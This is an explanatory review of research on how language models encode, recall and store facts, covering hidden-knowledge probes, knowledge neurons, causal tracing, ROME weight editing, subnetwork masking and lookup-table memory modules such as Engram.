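A wrong answer in a closed-book test may mean that the weights lack the fact, or that they store it but the question did not elicit it. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reported that BART struggled both to memorise facts and to answer questions using the facts it had memorised.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these failures in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Since the weights of many of these models are not public, they relied on behaviour and not on probes. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and asked every question eight times. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. They then defined two terms:

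- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the missing answer.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes all four of a set of ordinary questions. Two ask for the object and two ask in reverse for the subject, each pair in two wordings.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts without step-by-step reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than encoding, is now the main limit on factual accuracy in the strongest models. Encoding was still a major limit in the smaller Gemma 3 family, where the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts and the model with 27 billion failed to encode 23 per cent.

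Part of the gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing four of four. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would encode 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). Results for the same fact are not independent, so this calculation does not explain the study's figures, but it shows how large a gap the definitions alone could produce. The long passages may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

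Their other comparisons are more convincing, since they apply the same standard to different facts or questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from unpopular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent of those from popular pages and 63.3 per cent of those from unpopular ones. GPT-5 did better when asked for the object (82.9 per cent) than when asked for the subject (74 per cent). With multiple-choice questions, asking for the subject was no harder, so the models could recognise links that they failed to produce.

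Reasoning before answering also helped mainly with encoded facts. Models trained to reason used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but no more than 20 per cent of facts they did not encode. The facts required no chain of inference, so Calderon and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

But changing the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Wording had mattered a good deal for BERT, which could only fill in gaps and had not been trained to answer questions.

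### Hidden knowledge

Probes can detect knowledge that a model's answers do not show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by how well a model ranks possible answers to a question. For any method of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

They call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one.

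Their internal method was a linear probe that read the model's hidden state for a question with a proposed answer and predicted whether the answer was correct. The table shows one of their examples, with scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The third column gives the probability that the model generates the answer. The fourth gives the probability of "True" when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct.

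| Answer | Correct | Generation | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and the probe ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in all eight. K depends only on this order, so it doesn't matter that the probe gives even the correct answers a probability below one half.

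Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external method. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. In 7.2 per cent of cases, no sampled answer was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer once the researchers added it to the list. A random ranking would also do this in one case out of ten if there were nine incorrect answers. But the probe had not simply learned to prefer answers the model was likely to give, because it would then have ranked these correct answers low.

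The probe's training data did not include the facts in the test, so it could not have memorised them. It may have learned general signs of a plausible answer, such as that "BMW engines" is an odd name for a company. More importantly, it only had to recognise an answer it was given, which is easier than producing one. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

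Whether knowledge counts as hidden also depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for it with external methods. The definition requires the probe to beat every such method, but the study tried only a few and used one wording per question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of encoded facts that the right context would bring out.

### Bits per parameter

Two estimates of how much a model can store are commonly used. Li reports that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on synthetic facts. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter using random token sequences. The lower figure measures factual knowledge, while the higher one measures everything a model memorises, including anything it couldn't use to answer a question. Neither includes abilities such as parsing, because both experiments used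 material that no general rule could predict.

For a model with one billion parameters, the estimates give

1,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes

1,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes

The weights take up 2,000 megabytes if each is a 16-bit number, so the estimates are roughly an eighth and a little over a fifth of that.

Li estimates that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, enough to identify one of some 500 possible years. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store at most about 220 million such years, and only if it were trained ideally and on nothing else. A real model also needs its weights to process language and recognise the institutions' names, and an obscure founding year may appear too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it.

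## Locating stored knowledge in the weights

Estimates of bits per parameter give an upper limit on how much a model can store, but they do not show where a particular fact is stored. Probes do not show this either, because they read activations. If a probe recovers "Florence" from the vector at "Dante" in layer 10, the association could come from the weights of layer 10 or any earlier layer. To find stored knowledge, researchers have interpreted weight matrices directly, switched off individual units, rewritten weights, and deleted all the weights that a task does not need.

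### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The perceptron inside each transformer layer, which most papers call a feed-forward layer, is the usual place to look. According to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, perceptrons hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Leaving out constant terms, they write the output for an input vector x as

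FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σ f(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

K and V are weight matrices, and f is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Row i of K is a key, kᵢ, and row i of V is its value, vᵢ. The better the input matches a key, the more of that key's value the perceptron adds to its output. Unlike the keys in the attention step, these keys are weights.

Suppose x = (1, 2), the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and their values are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5). The dot products of x with the keys are 1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1, 2 and 0. The third value is multiplied by 0, so the output is 1 × (3, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2).

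The formula also fits a perceptron with random weights, so it does not show that the keys and values contain knowledge. Geva and colleagues therefore examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that matched each key best. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

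The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to unfinished time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Repeated words and phrases dominated in layers 1 to 9, and shared topics in layers 10 to 16. But only one person annotated each key. The 25 texts are also extreme cases from a collection of over 100 million tokens, so the patterns may not describe what a key responds to in ordinary text.

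Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the model's output vectors, which gives a ranking of possible next tokens. They then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is still low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

A single key-value pair rarely determines a prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. Most of the published patterns are not facts about the world. The study therefore supports the view that perceptrons detect patterns and promote suitable next words, but it does not show that a fact such as Dante's birthplace has its own key.

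### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for the units responsible for individual facts. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron, as the term is used in this literature, as one key together with its value. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

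Dai and colleagues gave BERT cloze queries such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron at the position of the missing word:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫ P′(αw̄) dα, integrated from α = 0 to 1

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets the activation to w, and P′ is the derivative of P. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), the amount the correct answer's probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

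Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording of a query. Dai and colleagues therefore used several wordings for each fact, about nine on average, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the required share of wordings until the average for each relation was between two and five neurons. The resulting average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact therefore largely reflects their settings and does not measure how many neurons store a fact.

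Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation strength instead, the same changes had almost no effect. Part of this difference comes from how the neurons were selected, because the score favours neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The correct answer also kept about 71 per cent of its probability when the neurons were set to zero, so the rest of the network still supported it.

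Two further tests are more independent. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on texts chosen for the subject alone. Dai and colleagues also tried to change the facts BERT predicted by editing the value vectors of about four neurons, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, and never did when they edited random neurons.

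Some of these neurons are shared between facts. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some knowledge neurons may therefore represent the relation "capital of" more than the link between Ireland and Dublin.

### Tracing one fact

Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, but Dai and colleagues had examined only the position of the missing word. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, examined every position in GPT-2 XL, a next-token model with 1.5 billion parameters. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, requires three runs:

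1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy one saved vector, from a single position and layer, back into the model. The later steps then run as usual.

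The indirect effect of the copied vector is

P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If copying one vector raised the probability to 0.5, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.499.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. For the Space Needle, that token is the last one in "Needle". Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there.

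Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the perceptrons and the attention steps separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the perceptrons and was 1.6 points for attention. In another test, they restored a vector in a low layer but held the perceptrons at that position in their corrupted state. The restored vector then lost its effect, so the effect depended on what later perceptrons added.

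"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesises that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers recognise the subject and add its properties to the subject's vector, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any one of these perceptrons could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting the fact with ROME

Causal tracing copies activations, so it shows where information about Seattle passes through the model but not which weights supplied it. To test their hypothesis on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes W, the second weight matrix of the perceptron in one middle layer, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris.

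ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value v = Wk for a key k. Here the key is the whole vector of activations inside the perceptron, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each row of weights as a separate key. The edit has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 random openings and average the activations inside the perceptron at the last subject token. This gives k*.
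2. **Find the value.** They search for an output vector v* that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the search keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the building does not turn into something else.
3. **Change the matrix.** They replace W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys usually occur. The edit uses C to keep the values returned for other keys nearly unchanged. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one.

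A small example shows the effect. Let C be the identity matrix, W = [2, 0; 1, 1] and k* = (1, 0). The current value is Wk* = (2, 1). If v* = (0, 3), the difference is (−2, 2), and the formula adds it to the first column:

W′ = [0, 0; 3, 1]

Now W′k* = (0, 3), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k*, so its value stays the same. The key (0.5, 1) overlaps with k*, so its value shifts by (−1, 1), half of the full change. An edit can therefore alter the model's answers about subjects with similar keys.

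After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time on a test with 10,000 facts, up from 22.2 per cent. Fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6 per cent, so this score alone does not support the hypothesis. Better evidence comes from a second test with false statements, where Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects unchanged, while competing methods failed at one or the other.

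Barez and colleagues report that editing models with ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged their general abilities, and that newer methods such as AlphaEdit have largely reduced this damage.

An edit can also succeed wherever a model has a suitable matrix, because any linear map can serve as this kind of memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, to insert false associations such as Emmanuel Macron being the president of England. A successful edit shows that a matrix can store a new association, but the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

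### Why tracing does not show where to edit

If tracing finds the weights that store a fact, editing should work best in the layer where tracing finds the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it with ROME in nine different layers. They measured success by

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

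where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.98, the score is 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98.

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, because tracing effects are large in the early layers on average. ROME and MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9, and editing worked even for the many facts whose largest tracing effects were outside that range. In layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

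These percentages need some care because the rewrite scores left little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99 per cent in layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last. The 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly the poor results in the last layer. However, a successful edit is weak confirmation of a trace, since the edit would have succeeded in almost any tested layer. Hase and colleagues also report the same result with other editing methods, success measures, models and data sets.

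They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one version, called fact forcing, the input contained noise and the edit had to restore the correct answer. Tracing effects predicted editing success here, but only weakly, and always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing by tracing effects.

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without replacing it. Suppose the perceptrons in layers 3 and 17 each add 3 to the logit for "Seattle". If an edit to layer 6 adds 10 to the logit for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", although the weights that favoured "Seattle" have not changed. Barez and colleagues similarly note that transformers can hold the same information in many components, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

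Saying that a fact is "stored" in a model can mean several things, and one can be true without the others. Tracing identifies vectors that carry enough information to restore an answer, switching off neurons identifies units that contribute to it, and editing identifies weights that can change it. All three are compatible with the claim that a model's ability to state a fact depends on the values of its weights, but none shows that the fact has a single location. The locations they identify also depend on where researchers look, since Dai and colleagues worked at the missing word and Meng and colleagues found their main site at the subject.

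### Finding an ability by deleting weights

An ability such as parsing has no single answer to trace or rewrite, and an ordinary probe may have learned part of it by itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched for the ability within the model's own weights instead. Their probe learns a mask m with a 0 or 1 for each weight w:

w′ = m × w

The mask deletes some weights and keeps the others at their pretrained values. What remains is a subnetwork that should perform the task.

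On the pretrained model, this probe was much more accurate than a hidden-layer probe on every task. With random weights, it was much less accurate than the hidden-layer probe on dependency parsing and on recognising names. A mask contains one bit per weight, which could be enough to encode a good deal of the task, but the low scores on random weights suggest that the mask did not learn those two tasks by itself.

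In the pretrained model, the subnetwork left after masking for parts of speech was in the lowest layers, followed by those for dependencies and names. This matches the order in the abstract of Tenney and colleagues' BERT pipeline paper. In the random model, the remaining weights were spread evenly across the layers, so the architecture alone does not explain the order. But deleting weights creates a different network, and the full model may not parse sentences the same way as the subnetwork.

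Different abilities can also share weights. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), which presents software for this kind of analysis, describes a two-layer transformer with one sparse subnetwork for addition and another for multiplication. The two overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's perceptron.

There is good evidence that some abilities depend on particular attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. For example, an induction head continues repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", it attends back to the first occurrence and raises the probability of "C". Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in which these heads formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period that the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. One-layer models developed this ability only after the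 researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the mechanism. That experiment supports a causal link between the heads and the ability, which the timing alone could not establish.

The location of such an ability can change during training. According to Barez and colleagues, some induction heads later become function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task shown by examples in a prompt. The function vector heads come to dominate learning from such examples. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. A map of where a model keeps an ability may therefore be out of date after further training.

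### The same fact under different tasks

Most of these studies test a fact in only one format, usually an incomplete sentence. In a database, the same record that France's capital is Paris can answer both an open question and a multiple-choice question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests whether language models work this way.

They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, in six formats, including open questions, gaps to fill, multiple-choice questions and statements to verify. If all formats drew on one store of knowledge, a fact the model could already supply in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. This prediction failed in 47.9 per cent of 1,031 test cases, and in 50.3 per cent for a related model with 32 billion parameters.

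This result does not rule out a single store. A model counted as having mastered a format once it could supply a quarter of the facts, so it might still have been unable to supply the harder ones. A weak association may also be enough to recognise Paris among four options but not to produce the name. The results fit this explanation. Leaving aside statement verification, facts that first appeared in a recognition format were available in the other formats on time in only 3 to 42 per cent of cases. For facts that first appeared in a format requiring the model to produce the answer, the range was 40 to 90 per cent. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that recognition requires less knowledge.

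Their second experiment looked for the components behind each combination of fact and task in OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). They trained a mask that selects a small set of neurons and attention heads under three conditions:

- **Necessity:** switching the components off makes the model fail on this fact in this task.
- **Sufficiency:** if placeholder characters replace the subject in the prompt, copying in the components' activations from a normal run restores the answer.
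- **Specificity:** neither intervention affects the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

For countries and their official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the selected components lowered accuracy by 29 to 89 per cent on the targeted combination and by at most 8 per cent elsewhere. Copying their activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. These figures come from wordings not used to train the masks. The procedure excluded components it had already selected, so the sets for different tasks could not overlap. Without this rule, they overlapped only slightly.

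The experiment is good evidence that a fact can depend on different components in different tasks. It is weaker evidence against a shared store, because the specificity condition steers the search away from components that several tasks share. The sufficiency test also uses activations from a run in which the model's input included the subject, so the selected components may only pass on an answer that other weights supplied. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute and that they did not measure how many sets of components encode a fact.

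They also tested what happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's loss of accuracy, in per cent, on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Components switched off | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the task being tested | 20–72 | 12–30 |
| Those for whichever other task did the most damage | up to 8 | 11–31 |

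Reasoning made the model less dependent on the components for the task at hand and more dependent on those for other tasks. This may partly explain why, as Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found, reasoning helps models recall facts that they encode but cannot supply directly. It also means that an edit or deletion tested in only one format may leave the fact available in another format, or after a few sentences of reasoning.

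### Lookup tables with known locations

Some developers have begun to build models in which the location of stored patterns is known in advance. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University. Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers waste several early layers on piecing together common names and phrases that a table could supply at once.

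At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to a fixed length. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence of tokens into a row number, selects rows from large tables of learned vectors. The module then compares the result e with the model's current vector h and computes a gate α between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + α × We

W is a learned matrix, and the formula leaves out a final smoothing step over neighbouring positions. If the stored pattern does not suit the context, α should be close to zero.

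Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter version with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The larger gain on reasoning suggests that the table does more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct fixed phrases. Smaller models did best when the table received 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token.

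Because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, anyone with the model can calculate which rows it will look up for "Space Needle". But different phrases can share a row, and each row contains a learned vector that people can't read directly. The link to Seattle could be in that vector or in the weights of a later layer, so researchers would still need interventions to find it.

Another approach, gradient routing, uses training to control where knowledge is stored. Barez and colleagues describe it as restricting which parameters can change when the model learns about a chosen concept. This concentrates the relevant computation in one region of the network, which developers can later switch off.
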